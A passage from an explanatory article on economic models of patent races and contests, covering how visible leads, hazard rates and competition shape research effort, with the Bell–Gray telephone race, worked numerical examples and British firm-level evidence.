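# Observable progress and effort in patent races and contests

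## Races, contests and what rivals can see of each other

Economists call a competition a race when the first to reach a goal takes all or most of the prize. Patents are their standard example, and since the late 1970s they have modelled how hard rivals in such a race will work. A widely repeated idea from this work is that rivals work hardest when they are level, and that a large visible lead discourages whoever is behind. The idea is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because journalists, governments and research groups publish estimates of which developer or country is ahead, and those developers and governments can read them.

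The telephone shows how much a race can depend on what rivals know. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) recounts how the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech along a wire on 14 February 1876. Alexander Graham Bell, a 29-year-old teacher of the deaf and an amateur inventor, filed a patent application. A few hours later, Elisha Gray, a professional inventor with almost a decade of electrical patents, filed a caveat, which was a formal notice of an idea that the inventor meant to develop and patent later. Both men had come to the telephone while trying to invent a telegraph that could carry many messages on one wire at once, for which the industry would have paid a great deal.

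Bell and Gray each knew a little about the other. Gray showed his equipment to telegraph experts in May 1874, and when Bell heard of Gray's work, he immediately sped up his own. By the summer of 1875 each suspected the other of spying, and each thought he was ahead but feared that the other might make the decisive breakthrough. Gray then persuaded himself not to worry, writing to his attorney in October that Bell was spending all his energies on a "talking telegraph" with no commercial value at present. But according to *The Speaking Telegraph* (2017), a history of the invention, Bell's backer, the Boston lawyer Gardiner Hubbard, knew that Gray was close behind and rushed Bell's application to Washington without waiting for his final approval.

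Hubbard would probably have hurried just as much with a clear view of Gray's progress, because if Gray's caveat had arrived first, the Patent Office would have had to hold long hearings on who conceived the idea before it could issue a patent. After the filings, Gray's attorney wrote to Gray's financial backer that Bell had applied, and that a full application from Gray the next day could still hold up Bell's patent. Gray's side then knew its position almost exactly, but the attorney and backer both advised against a fight, and Gray dropped the matter. That June he watched Bell demonstrate the telephone and still thought its commercial value would be limited. Gray had misjudged the prize, and better information about the gap between him and Bell would not have corrected that. Because effort depends on both the prize and the gap, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the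 other.

### Effort, hazard rates and equilibrium

A race has a fixed goal but no set end date. A contest, or tournament, usually has a fixed end date, and the prize goes to whoever has done best by then, as in an architectural competition. This difference affects the value of a lead, because the leader in a race may end it at any moment, while a follower in a contest knows how much time is left.

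*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models a race in which the loser can still earn a payoff by imitating, though a smaller one than the winner's. Firms work harder as the winner's payoff grows and less hard as the imitator's grows.

Effort is any costly input a rival chooses, such as research spending, hours or the number of attempts. Models nearly always assume that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, since a firm in a hurry pays for overtime, duplicates work and tries its less promising ideas. Reinganum sets the cost of working at a given pace to half the square of that pace, so doubling the pace quadruples the cost. A rational firm adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings. Information about a rival can change how much effort the firm chooses, because expected winnings depend on the chance of finishing first.

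Firms cannot choose when a discovery will happen, so in most of these models effort determines a firm's hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time of a breakthrough, given that none has happened yet. A firm with a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year waits ten years on average. If it competes with a rival whose rate is 0.2, the two rates add to 0.3 and the average wait for the first success falls to three years and four months. The rival is more likely to win, but it still loses one race in three.

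Each firm's best level of effort depends on what its rivals do, and their best effort depends in turn on its own. Economists handle this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which every firm is doing the best it can given the choices of the rest. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome for the firms, since every firm may want all of them to slow down even though none will do so alone.

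### Why the early models could not ask the question

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied whether more competition brings more innovation. Identical firms each make a single investment at the start, which sets their hazard rate of discovery, and then wait. Loury found that with more rivals, each firm invests less, but the first discovery still comes sooner on average.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the prize is worth $72 million, a firm's hazard rate per decade is the square root of its spending in millions of dollars, and nobody minds waiting. With two firms, each spends $9 million in equilibrium, and the discovery takes 20 months on average. With three firms, each spends only $8 million, but total spending rises from $18 million to $24 million and the average wait falls to about 14 months.

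In Loury's model, each firm spends less when it has more rivals because firms commit all their money on the first day, so a new rival lowers their chance of winning without lowering their costs. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model in *Market Structure and Innovation*, which borrows Loury's title, so that firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. A new rival then shortens the time a firm expects to pay, and each firm spends at a higher rate when there are more of them. Under the same square-root rule, adding a third firm raises each firm's rate of spending by 44 percent. Reinganum thought the pay-as-you-go version more realistic, since firms can and would stop once they have lost. Much else in this literature also depends on accounting assumptions that seem minor.

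Neither model lets a firm observe its rival partway through the race and adjust its effort. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) is also static, with each firm choosing its level of effort once. Reinganum let firms vary their effort over time and, in principle, make it depend on how much knowledge each side had accumulated. In equilibrium, effort rises over time on a schedule that every firm could have written down before the start, regardless of how much knowledge each side accumulates.

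The reason is that these models assume an exponential distribution, under which each new piece of research is as likely as any other to succeed. A firm that has failed for ten years is therefore no closer to success than when it started. Reinganum assumed that firms keep their findings secret, but secrecy hardly matters in this model, because a firm that saw its rival's findings would go on exactly as before. Reinganum was explicit that the result would not hold under a different distribution.

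Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such a game is not really a race, because no firm in it can ever pull ahead. This means that no firm can respond to being behind, as real competitors seem to do. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the example of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence human DNA. After the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply raised its pace. To model such behaviour, economists had to give firms positions that their rivals could see, as Grossman and Shapiro (1987) did with a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition*.

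### The gap, the belief and the announcement

Once firms have positions, "who is ahead" can refer to the true gap between rivals, what each rival believes about the gap, or what a third party announces about it. The true gap is how much further one rival has to go than the other. People often confuse these three meanings, and the race to invent the telephone shows why they should not. In 1875 Bell and Gray each believed himself ahead, so at least one of them was setting his pace by a mistaken belief.

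Belief is what drives effort, and even Loury's model gives it some work to do. A firm there responds to a faster rival by investing more, up to the point where the two are equally fast, and beyond that point it invests less. In the two-firm example, a firm that expects its rival to match it spends $9 million. If it expects a rival four times as fast as that, it should spend about $4.6 million, and if it expects one a third as fast, about $7.1 million. It will spend these sums whether or not the expectation is right. (The belief here concerns the rival's speed. In these memoryless models the rival's accumulated progress would still change nothing.)

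Most models of races with visible progress vary the true gap between rivals and assume that both sides see it, so their beliefs are correct and there is nothing left to announce. Fudenberg and colleagues relaxed this assumption in one of their examples, where firms see each other's progress only after a lag. But the lag only affects how well rivals can watch each other, and nobody outside the race decides what to tell them.

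Patent offices keep applications secret for a time after filing, so two companies can race for the same invention without either knowing it. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, written by one of two researchers who used this secrecy to detect such races, estimates that 10 to 11 percent of all patents are involved in races, with 16 percent in computing and 5 percent in biotechnology. The losers were almost three times as likely as the winners to abandon the invention. These firms learn of the race only after it ends, so the news can affect only what they do next. A contest organiser has more freedom and can choose a feedback policy, which is a rule for what contestants learn about progress and when.

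The effect of an announcement depends on what rivals already knew. If both sides have good intelligence, they learn nothing new about the gap from a published ranking, though each may learn that the other now knows about it, or their funders may find out. If the rivals have been guessing, the ranking can change their behavior a lot, even when it is wrong.

News of a lead can also reach people outside the race and prompt them to enter. William Orton, the president of Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, learned of Gray's progress and feared that if Gray got a patent, Western Union would face an expensive licence or a new competitor. *The Speaking Telegraph* recounts that Orton put Thomas Edison on the problem in July 1875. Gray's apparent success had brought in a formidable third rival. A model with two firms and a fixed prize leaves out this kind of entry.

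So a publisher cannot predict the effect of an estimate solely from a finding that large gaps discourage followers. The finding concerns the gap itself, while the publisher controls only the announcement and has to consider whose beliefs it will shift and how far.

### Effort, speed and benefit

Even if an announcement makes rivals work harder, it may not be a success, because effort, the speed of discovery and social benefit can move in different directions.

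Each extra dollar a firm spends adds less speed than the one before, so a given total brings discovery sooner on average when rivals split it evenly. In the square-root example, two firms spending $9 million each make the discovery in 20 months on average, while a single firm spending $18 million needs 28. News that drives one competitor out could therefore slow discovery even if the survivor increased its spending by the full amount the loser had been spending. The calculation would change if the survivor could build on the loser's results, but these models rule that out.

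Faster research can also fail to benefit society. In the same example, a third firm adds $6 million to total spending and brings the invention forward by about six months, which by assumption has no value to anyone. Loury's general result is less extreme but similar. For any given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society because it counts its own better odds of winning as a gain and ignores the matching fall in everyone else's. Too many firms also enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz add that a market can settle on research that is too fast and takes too few risks. Hopenhayn and Squintani, in work on the timing of patents, find that firms that fear being beaten may patent too early, which cuts short the research that would have improved the invention.

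Racing firms might still put in too little effort if a discovery is worth far more to the public than to the firm that makes it, a possibility these models mostly set aside. The sponsor of a contest pays a fixed prize and keeps the entries, so it gains from extra work while the contestants bear the cost. But extra effort can harm people outside the race when the quick way to the goal is to skip safety tests.

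When rivals learn who is ahead and by how much, some may speed up or give up, and people outside the race may or may not benefit. In the cases that follow, these effects depend on the size of the gap and on what the rivals believed beforehand.

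## Patent races in which each rival sees the other's progress

A firm that sees it is slightly behind may give up even though its chance of winning is still close to even. Fudenberg and colleagues showed why with a model in which a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, the total time it has spent on the research. Each firm can only stay in the race, at a fixed monthly cost, or leave for good. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but two firms that both stayed in until one succeeded would each expect a loss.

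Suppose one firm starts a week before the other. Both lose money in the early months, when a discovery is unlikely, in return for better odds later. Once a firm has enough experience, so little of the unprofitable period remains that it would continue whatever its rival did. The leader reaches that point a week sooner. From then on the follower cannot drive the leader out and would still expect a loss from racing to the end, so it should leave. But if it is going to leave then, the earlier months are a bad investment too, because they have the worst odds of a discovery. The follower can foresee all this, so it leaves on the first day. In this model, a head start of any length is enough for the leader to preempt its rival in this way.

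The follower leaves because only one firm can expect to profit from staying in the race, and the leader is sure to stay. If the prize were large enough for both firms to expect a profit, a week's lead would not drive either of them out. The result also holds when research involves no luck. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race to a finishing line and found that the winner often acts as it would with no rival.

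### How a follower stays in the race

Preemption also requires that the follower can never get ahead. In the example above, both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the gap between them never closes. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, so that a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the final one. A firm with less experience may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which is called leapfrogging. Its rival may then drop out. This possibility can keep both firms working through the first stage, even though they would lose money if both went on to the end.

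A follower can also leapfrog the leader without luck if the leader cannot see what the follower is doing. In a third example, firms need a fixed number of steps to finish, and in each period a firm can rest, take one step, or sprint and take two. A sprint costs more than twice as much as one step. Each firm learns what its rival did only after the period ends, so the length of a period is the observation lag.

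For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, a single step costs 1, and a sprint, which covers two steps, costs 3. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If both finish in the same period, the prize goes to whoever has gone further, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the follower sprints while the leader takes a single step, the follower pays 3 for an even chance of winning 10. If the leader also sprints, the follower loses the race and the 3 it spent.

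In equilibrium, both firms randomize. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would then prefer the cheaper single step. But if the leader were certain to take the single step, the follower would sprint. Each firm therefore sprints with a probability of 40 percent. When the leader doesn't sprint, it takes one step, and when the follower doesn't sprint, it quits. The follower's expected profit is zero, and the leader's is 7.

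In this model, a follower two or more steps behind always drops out, and no increase in the prize would bring it back, because it cannot draw level before the leader notices it catching up. Level rivals both sprint if they are near enough to the end. If the observation lag halves, so does the largest gap at which a follower will still compete, and as the lag approaches zero, any lead is enough to make the follower drop out. Prompt information about a rival's progress thus reduces competition, because the follower relies on catching up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues expected that a follower with a small disadvantage would still have something to gain where discovery is uncertain enough and the lag long enough.

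### The races of Harris and Vickers

Real firms can slow down as well as stay in or drop out. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) lets rivals choose how hard to work at each point in a race where progress depends partly on chance. Its main model is a one-dimensional race, also known as a tug-of-war. A counter starts on a line and moves one step towards a rival's end whenever that rival has a success. The rival whose end it reaches wins. Harris and Vickers proved that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. However, Zizzo's laboratory test, *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), found only limited support for the theory.

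Suppose two rivals compete in a tug-of-war for a prize of 1, which ends when one is three steps ahead, and neither discounts the future. Each rival's effort *x* is the hazard rate at which it gains a step, and it costs *x*²/2 per unit of time. When the rivals are level, each works at a rate of 0.318. When one is a step ahead, the leader still works at 0.318 but the follower drops to 0.159. With a two-step lead, the leader slows to 0.159 and the follower to 0.040. Total effort is therefore 0.637 when the rivals are level, 0.478 with a one-step lead and 0.199 with a two-step lead.

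A rival that is far behind gains little from one success because it would probably still lose. The leader can then relax a little because it faces little opposition. When the two are level, both have a lot to gain from the next success because it makes one of them the favourite. In a tug-of-war, level rivals are as far as possible from the end of the game, so closeness to the goal cannot be why they work so hard.

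A tug-of-war is an odd model of research, however, because each success by one side cancels a success by the other. A firm does not normally lose what it has learned when a rival makes a discovery. For their second model, Harris and Vickers used a two-dimensional race, in which each firm has its own distance to the goal and never moves backwards. They could establish the same pattern in this model only under certain conditions.

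Later work extended the tug-of-war result and showed that it is delicate. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, found a similar discouragement effect in a version with continuous movement, for a wider class of costs and for rivals who may differ from each other. Hammond (2022), in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, analysed a tug-of-war on a line with no ends, where each player's chance of winning a turn equals its share of the money spent on that turn. Both players spend heavily around one position, which Hammond calls the battlefield. Away from it both cut back, and the losing player cuts back much faster. Each position on the line has a separate equilibrium in which it is the battlefield, so where the players spend most depends on where each expects the other to spend heavily.

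These equilibria exist only if the two players value winning almost equally, to within about one part in ten thousand. On a long finite line, a difference of that size is enough to shift dominance from one player to the other. Hammond (2025), in *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost*, found that in a continuous version they exist only if the players value winning exactly equally. A player who wants the prize slightly less foresees that its rival will outspend it and stops trying. Most models of races give both rivals the same prize, so they leave out this source of discouragement, which does not depend on who is ahead.

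### A two-step race in full

The two-dimensional race is easiest to follow in the short version that Grossman and Shapiro studied, where each of two firms must complete two steps and immediately sees when the other completes one. In the example here, as in the tug-of-war above, the prize is 1, there is no discounting, and effort *x* costs *x*²/2.

The value of a firm's position, *V*, is the firm's chance of winning from there multiplied by the prize, minus its expected spending. *V* rises by *G* if the firm completes its next step and falls by *L* if its rival does. The rival works at rate *y*.

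A little more effort costs *x* per unit and brings in *G* per unit, so the best choice is

*x* = *G*.

As long as neither firm completes a step, the firm's position and its value stay the same. Expected gains must therefore equal the cost of effort plus expected losses, or *xG* = *x*²/2 + *yL*. Putting *x* in place of *G* gives

*x*²/2 = *yL*.

These two equations are enough to solve the race, starting from the end.

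When both firms are one step away, a firm that succeeds wins the prize, so *G* = 1 − *V*. If its rival succeeds, the firm is left with nothing, so *L* = *V*. The firms are in the same position, so they choose the same effort, and the second equation becomes *x*²/2 = *xV*, or *V* = *x*/2. The first equation then gives *x* = 1 − *x*/2. Each firm's effort is 2/3, or 0.667, and its position is worth 1/3.

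**One firm a step away and the other two.** Call the leader's effort *a* and the follower's *b*. The leader's success wins the prize, so its position is worth 1 − *a*. The follower's success only makes the race level, which is worth 1/3, so its position is worth 1/3 − *b*. If the follower succeeds, the leader's value falls from 1 − *a* to 1/3. If the leader succeeds, the follower loses all it has. The second equation, written once for each firm, becomes

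*a*²/2 = *b*(2/3 − *a*) and *b*²/2 = *a*(1/3 − *b*).

The solution is *a* = 0.379 and *b* = 0.251. The leader's position is worth 0.621 and the follower's 0.083.

When both firms are two steps away, the first to succeed becomes the leader and the other the follower. So *x* = 0.621 − *V*, and *x*²/2 = *x*(*V* − 0.083). Together these give *x* = (2/3)(0.621 − 0.083) = 0.359, and each firm's position is worth *V* = 0.262.

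| Steps left | Effort of each firm | Total effort | Value of each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 0.359 and 0.359 | 0.717 | 0.262 and 0.262 |
| One and two | 0.379 and 0.251 | 0.630 | 0.621 and 0.083 |
| One and one | 0.667 and 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.333 and 0.333 |

When one firm completes its first step, the follower cuts its effort by 30 percent and the leader raises its own by about 6 percent, so total effort falls from 0.717 to 0.630. The follower then wins about one race in five. If it catches up, total effort more than doubles, to 1.333.

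The leader works harder than the follower because its next success ends the race, whereas the follower's next success only brings it into a contest that takes a lot of effort. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, isolates this motive in a model where rivals compete over several periods to be ahead. In the last period the leader and the follower work equally hard, because the leader stands to lose exactly what the follower stands to gain. In the period before, the leader works harder because keeping its lead also spares it the effort of a close final period.

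The jump from 0.630 to 1.333 has two causes. The firms are closer to each other, and they are also closer to the goal, with a combined two steps left instead of three. Adding a third step to the race and solving it in the same way separates these causes. With one firm a single step from the goal and the other three steps away, total effort is 0.239. With both firms two steps away, it is 0.717. The firms have a combined four steps left in each case, so closing the gap by itself triples total effort. If both firms then move from two steps away to one, the gap stays at zero and total effort rises by a further 86 percent. An observer who saw two rivals speed up near the end of a real race could not tell from that alone whether the narrow gap or the nearby prize was responsible.

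The follower in this example slows down but never quits, because the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. If each firm must also pay a fixed cost of 0.05 per unit of time to stay in the race, a firm drops out as soon as it falls behind. Before any firm has taken a step, total effort is 1.040, much higher than without the fixed cost, because the first firm to take a step will face no more competition. That firm then continues alone with an effort of 0.316. This result is close to the two-stage race of Fudenberg and colleagues, and it suggests that whether a follower is preempted (quits) or only discouraged (slows down) depends mainly on the cost of staying in the race.

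Grossman and Shapiro also asked whether the leader would sell its first result to the follower. In the worked race, a sale would put both firms one step from the goal and cut the average wait for the discovery from 1.89 units of time to 0.75. But the follower would gain 0.250 and the leader would lose 0.287, so they could not agree on a price. Their combined payoff would fall because they would compete harder for the same prize. Grossman and Shapiro found that a sale can become worthwhile when firms discount the future heavily, which makes finishing sooner worth more to them.

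### When the follower tries harder

Grossman and Shapiro proved that some of the pattern in the worked race holds whenever cost rises at an increasing rate with effort. The leader outworks the follower if the two steps are equally difficult, and both work harder if the follower catches up. It is less certain whether a firm works harder when it first pulls ahead. The leader has less to fear from a discouraged rival, which is a reason to slow down. But if it discounts the future, it also has a reason to speed up, because the prize is now closer. Grossman and Shapiro call this second influence the pure progress effect. It is missing from the worked race only because the firms there do not discount the future.

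The follower, too, can slow down because its next success is worth less than before, or speed up because the leader has become faster. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations over a wide range of costs and prizes, and the follower never sped up. They did construct an example in which it does. Each firm has only two speeds, a slow one that is free and a fast one that is costly, and both firms go slowly until one of them completes the first step, when both switch to the fast speed.

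Economists had already been debating whether the leader or the follower tries harder. Rasmusen calls this the Avis question, after the car-rental company that advertised itself as the number two that tried harder. Rasmusen takes the names of the two possible answers from a 1986 paper by Vickers. Under increasing dominance, the leader tries harder and tends to stay ahead, while under action-reaction, the follower tries harder and the lead tends to change hands.

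Much of the early disagreement was about what being ahead meant. Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that an established monopolist will outspend a challenger if a monopoly earns more than two competing firms would together, since the monopolist has more to lose. Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1985, because an established firm that invents a better product destroys its own profits from the old one. But her established firm leads only in the market and has no head start on the next invention. Among models with real head starts, the two-step race of Grossman and Shapiro, the races of Harris and Vickers and a 1987 model by Lippman and McCardle all point towards increasing dominance.

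Doraszelski challenged that consensus in 2003. In the stepwise models, a firm's past work on its current step does not improve its chance of completing that step, just as in the memoryless races of Loury and Reinganum. Doraszelski gave each firm a stock of knowledge that grows with its research, slowly decays, and raises its hazard rate even when it is doing no new research. For example, experiments that a laboratory has already started on bacterial cultures may produce the discovery next month whether or not it starts any more.

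This gives the leader a reason to spend less, which Doraszelski calls the pure knowledge effect. A firm with a large stock of knowledge already has a good chance of success, so it can save money without hurting its prospects much, while the follower can't. Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 729 combinations of assumptions in which the hazard rate rises in proportion to knowledge, and set aside a few percent where the calculations were unreliable. In all the rest, the follower spent more than the leader. For a given combined stock of knowledge, total spending was also lowest when the two firms were level, the reverse of the usual pattern.

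A follower that spends more than the leader can still be less likely to win. In one example, the leader starts with a large stock of knowledge and the follower with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout and narrows the gap, but wins only 28 percent of the time.

The results change if knowledge has increasing returns, so that each addition raises the hazard rate by more than the last. The leader then has a strong reason to keep investing, at least early on. Doraszelski solved another 729 cases in which the hazard rate rises with the square of knowledge. The follower spent more than the leader at every point in only 13 percent of them, and in 74 percent total spending was highest when the firms were level. Doraszelski also suspected that the leader would work harder if old knowledge were useless without new effort, as an unfinished design might be. *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*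 (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002) notes that preemption disappears in an earlier version of Doraszelski's model, and concludes that the way a model represents progress has a dramatic effect on the race.

A follower can also respond to a large gap by changing its method, a response that models with only one way to make progress leave out. *Two Ways to the Top* models two firms that compete on quality, where the usual kind of research costs the follower more the further it falls behind. Each firm can also try a "crazy" approach, which is less likely to work but costs the same whatever the gap. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy approach, and a single success takes it past the leader.

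Doraszelski pointed to evidence from industry that followers try to catch up. Khanna found in 1995 that makers of high-end computers who had fallen behind the technological frontier worked to regain it, and Lerner found in 1997 that disk-drive firms trailing the leader were more likely to innovate. These findings count against a general rule that followers give up, but they are weaker evidence about races, because computer and disk-drive makers sell products throughout and can come second without losing everything. Level firms in such industries may also have an extra motive to innovate, known as the escape-competition effect.

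It can even be hard to say which firm is the follower. In 2000, when the small chip company Transmeta unveiled a processor that used very little power, Intel promised to match it in the first half of 2001. Doraszelski treats this as a case of catching up. Intel was behind on power consumption, but it was by far the larger company and had more money to spend on closing the gap.

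## Industries in which firms innovate step by step

A company like Intel earns money from its current products while it works on better ones, whereas firms in a patent race earn nothing until one of them wins. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) model two such companies, which compete in the same market forever and each improve their technology one step at a time. Tougher competition makes neck-and-neck firms innovate more, because competing with an equal rival lowers their profits and pulling ahead would raise them. It makes a follower innovate less, because catching up would only bring it into that same competition.

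Each step lowers a firm's production costs. A firm that is one step ahead serves the whole market by setting a price just low enough to keep the follower out. Level firms split the market, and their profits depend on how hard they compete. Each earns half of what a leader would if they collude perfectly, and nothing if they undercut each other until the price equals their cost.

A follower has to catch up with the leader before it can pass. It can do so through its own research or by copying, and copying eventually succeeds even if the follower spends nothing on research. The model assumes that if the leader moved another step ahead, the follower would immediately learn the leader's previous technology. The lead therefore never exceeds one step, and the leader does no research because it would gain nothing from it.

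### The two effort rules

Let the leader's profit be 1 and a level firm's profit be 1 − *D*, where *D* measures the strength of competition. *D* is 0.5 when level firms collude perfectly and 1 when they compete away all their profits. A level firm that pulls ahead raises its profit from 1 − *D* to 1, a gain of *D*. A follower that catches up raises its profit from 0 to 1 − *D*. More competition therefore makes it more valuable to pull ahead and less valuable to catch up.

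The extra effort that level firms make because of competition is the escape-competition effect. Aghion and colleagues call the fall in the follower's effort the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in the 1940s that competition can weaken the incentive to innovate by reducing the rewards.

When the firms are level, each exerts effort *x*. When one is behind, it exerts effort *y*. As in the patent races above, effort costs half its square, so a firm's best effort equals its gain from a success. *x* is therefore also the value of moving from level to ahead, and *y* is the value of moving from behind to level. Copying adds *h* to the rate at which the follower catches up.

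If firms do not discount the future, a firm's long-run average income is the same wherever it starts, because the industry keeps moving between periods when firms are level and periods when one leads. In every position, a firm's current profit, minus its research costs, plus its expected net gain from changes in position, must equal that average.

The leader earns 1 and loses *x* when the follower catches up, which gives 1 − (*y* + *h*)*x*.

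A level firm earns 1 − *D* and spends *x*²/2. It innovates at rate *x* and gains *x* when it does. Its rival works equally hard, so the firm also loses *y* at rate *x*. The net total is 1 − *D* + *x*²/2 − *xy*.

The follower earns nothing, spends *y*²/2 and gains *y* at rate *y* + *h*, which gives *y*²/2 + *hy*.

Setting the leader's amount equal to the level firm's gives *x*²/2 + *hx* = *D*, so

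*x* = −*h* + √(*h*² + 2*D*).

Setting the level firm's amount equal to the follower's, and using the equation for *D*, gives

*y* = −(*h* + *x*) + √(*h*² + *x*² + 2).

Level effort rises with *D*. The follower's effort falls as *x* rises, so it falls with *D* too.

### Why innovation rises and then falls

The table shows three levels of competition with *h* = 0.5. The flow of innovations is the average number of steps per unit of time in one industry, including steps that only let a follower catch up with the leader.

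| Competition (*D*) | Effort of each level firm | Follower's effort | Share of industries that are level | Flow of innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.618 | 0.504 | 45% | 1.108 |
| 0.75 | 0.823 | 0.388 | 35% | 1.154 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 29% | 1.146 |

Level firms work harder than the follower even at *D* = 0.5, where pulling ahead and catching up each add 0.5 to profit before research costs. After those costs, a level firm earns 0.31 and a follower loses 0.13, while a leader keeps its full profit of 1 because it can stop doing research. Pulling ahead therefore adds 0.69 to net profit, and catching up adds 0.44. A similar motive makes the leader work harder than the follower in a two-step patent race, so competition for customers explains only part of the difference in effort. It does explain why the difference grows as *D* rises, until at *D* = 1 a level firm works more than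 three times as hard as a follower.

The inverted U comes from how long an industry stays in each state. A level industry becomes level again after two innovations, one that puts a firm ahead and one that lets the other catch up. Two level firms each succeed at rate *x*, so the industry stays level for 1/(2*x*) on average. It then stays uneven for an average of 1/(*y* + *h*). At *D* = 0.5 these times are 0.81 and 1.00, so two innovations take about 1.80 units of time.

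Raising *D* to 0.75 shortens the level period by 0.20 and lengthens the uneven one by 0.13, so innovations come faster. Raising *D* further to 1 shortens the level period by only 0.11 and lengthens the uneven one by 0.12, so innovations come slightly more slowly. The flow of innovations peaks at about *D* = 0.81.

In an economy with many such industries, the share that are level at any moment equals the share of time each one spends level. As competition increases, level industries become rarer, and more of the economy's innovation depends on followers who have little reason to work. Because of this change, which Aghion and colleagues call the composition effect, the economy as a whole can innovate less even as level firms work harder.

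In this example the inverted U is shallow, with a rise of 4 percent and a fall of less than 1 percent. With the leader's profit set at 1, it appears only if *h*, which measures how easy copying is, lies between about 0.19 and 0.66. More competition always reduces innovation when copying is harder than that, because industries stay uneven for so long, and always increases it when copying is easier, because firms are level so often.

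### Followers who are far behind

The limit of one step rules out large leads, which discourage followers most in a tug-of-war. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) had already studied a version without this limit in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*. Their model builds on the races of Harris and Vickers, who were both co-authors of the paper. In the model, competition depends on how readily customers switch between the two firms' products, and each firm's effort depends only on the current gap between the firms.

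When each innovation is very large, a one-step lead gives a firm almost all the profit it could earn, so the leader stops doing research, much as in the 2005 model. Level firms then work harder than followers. When each innovation is very small, leaders and level firms spend about the same on research, and a follower's effort is roughly proportional to the gap, so a follower five steps behind works about five times as hard as one a single step behind. This is the reverse of the discouragement effect.

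This happens because a follower in this version needs only one success to catch up, however far behind it is, so a success is worth more the further it has fallen behind. In a tug-of-war, one success closes only one step of the gap. Whether a large gap discourages a follower therefore depends heavily on whether it has to repeat each of the leader's steps or can go straight to the leader's current technology.

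Even a follower that can catch up in one go needs the prospect of profit to do research. If customers treat the two products as identical, level firms compete away their profits, so a follower gains almost nothing at first from drawing level. If innovations are also very small, the follower does almost no research.

More competition raised growth over most of the range that Aghion and colleagues examined, though sometimes growth rose and then fell. This inverted U appeared more reliably with copying. A little copying usually raised growth by making more industries neck-and-neck, but too much lowered growth by removing the reward for pulling ahead.

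### A contest with no finish line

Firms in a patent race work for a final prize, but in the step-by-step model no firm ever wins for good, and a firm's effort depends on how much its next step would raise its profit. The rules of the market therefore affect effort differently in the two models. If level firms in the worked example colluded perfectly, *D* would fall from 1 to 0.5 and each firm would cut its effort from 1.000 to 0.618. In a patent race, the same agreement on prices would not affect effort unless it also changed the value of the patent.

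All firms in this model see the gap between leader and follower, so the model alone does not predict what announcing the gap would do. A follower loses all its sales as soon as it falls behind, so the firms could hardly miss the gap. Rivals in a patent race, by contrast, have no sales to learn from. Although the model includes no lag between research and products, firms might still learn something from an announcement in a market where research runs years ahead, because they could infer from sales only where a rival stood some time ago.

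### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested the 2005 model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They started with every firm whose name began with a letter from A to L, added all firms that spent heavily on research, and removed those with missing data or large mergers. For each industry and year, they averaged the firms' US patents, giving more weight to patents that were often cited by later patents. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, so a value of 1 means prices just cover costs. This produced 354 observations.

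They then fitted a curve to the data, allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes over time that affected all of them. Patenting peaked at a profit margin of about 5 percent, close to the median. On the fitted curve, it was about a third lower at margins of 1 percent and 10 percent.

Innovation can change profit margins as well as respond to them, for example when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition that came from government policy. These included the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and the remedies that Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission imposed on particular industries. The curve hardly changed. When they replaced patents with research spending, it kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant. They had much less data for this test, because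 British firms did not have to report research spending before 1990.

An inverted U is only indirect evidence that level firms work harder, because other mechanisms can also produce one. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, point out that Kamien and Schwartz derived one in 1976 from a model of firms competing for a patent.

Two further predictions relate more directly to the model's mechanism. More competitive industries should have wider gaps between firms on average, because their firms spend less time level, and the inverted U should be steeper in industries where firms are closer together. Aghion and colleagues measured an industry's gap by how far its firms' productivity fell short of the best firm's, and they confirmed both predictions. Industries with smaller gaps also produced more patents at every level of competition.

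This last comparison is the closest the study comes to testing whether neck-and-neck firms try harder, but few of the firms were neck-and-neck. In the median industry, the average firm was about half as productive as the best. The "more level" group was the half of the sample with smaller gaps than that, so it could still include industries with a clear leader.

### Later tests

The most direct challenges use the same data. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, found that the relationship changed in the early 1980s, when the United States set up a new appeals court for patent cases. The court matters here because the study of British firms uses American patents. From 1973 to 1982, Correa found more innovation where there was more competition, with no decline at high levels of competition, and after that no relationship.

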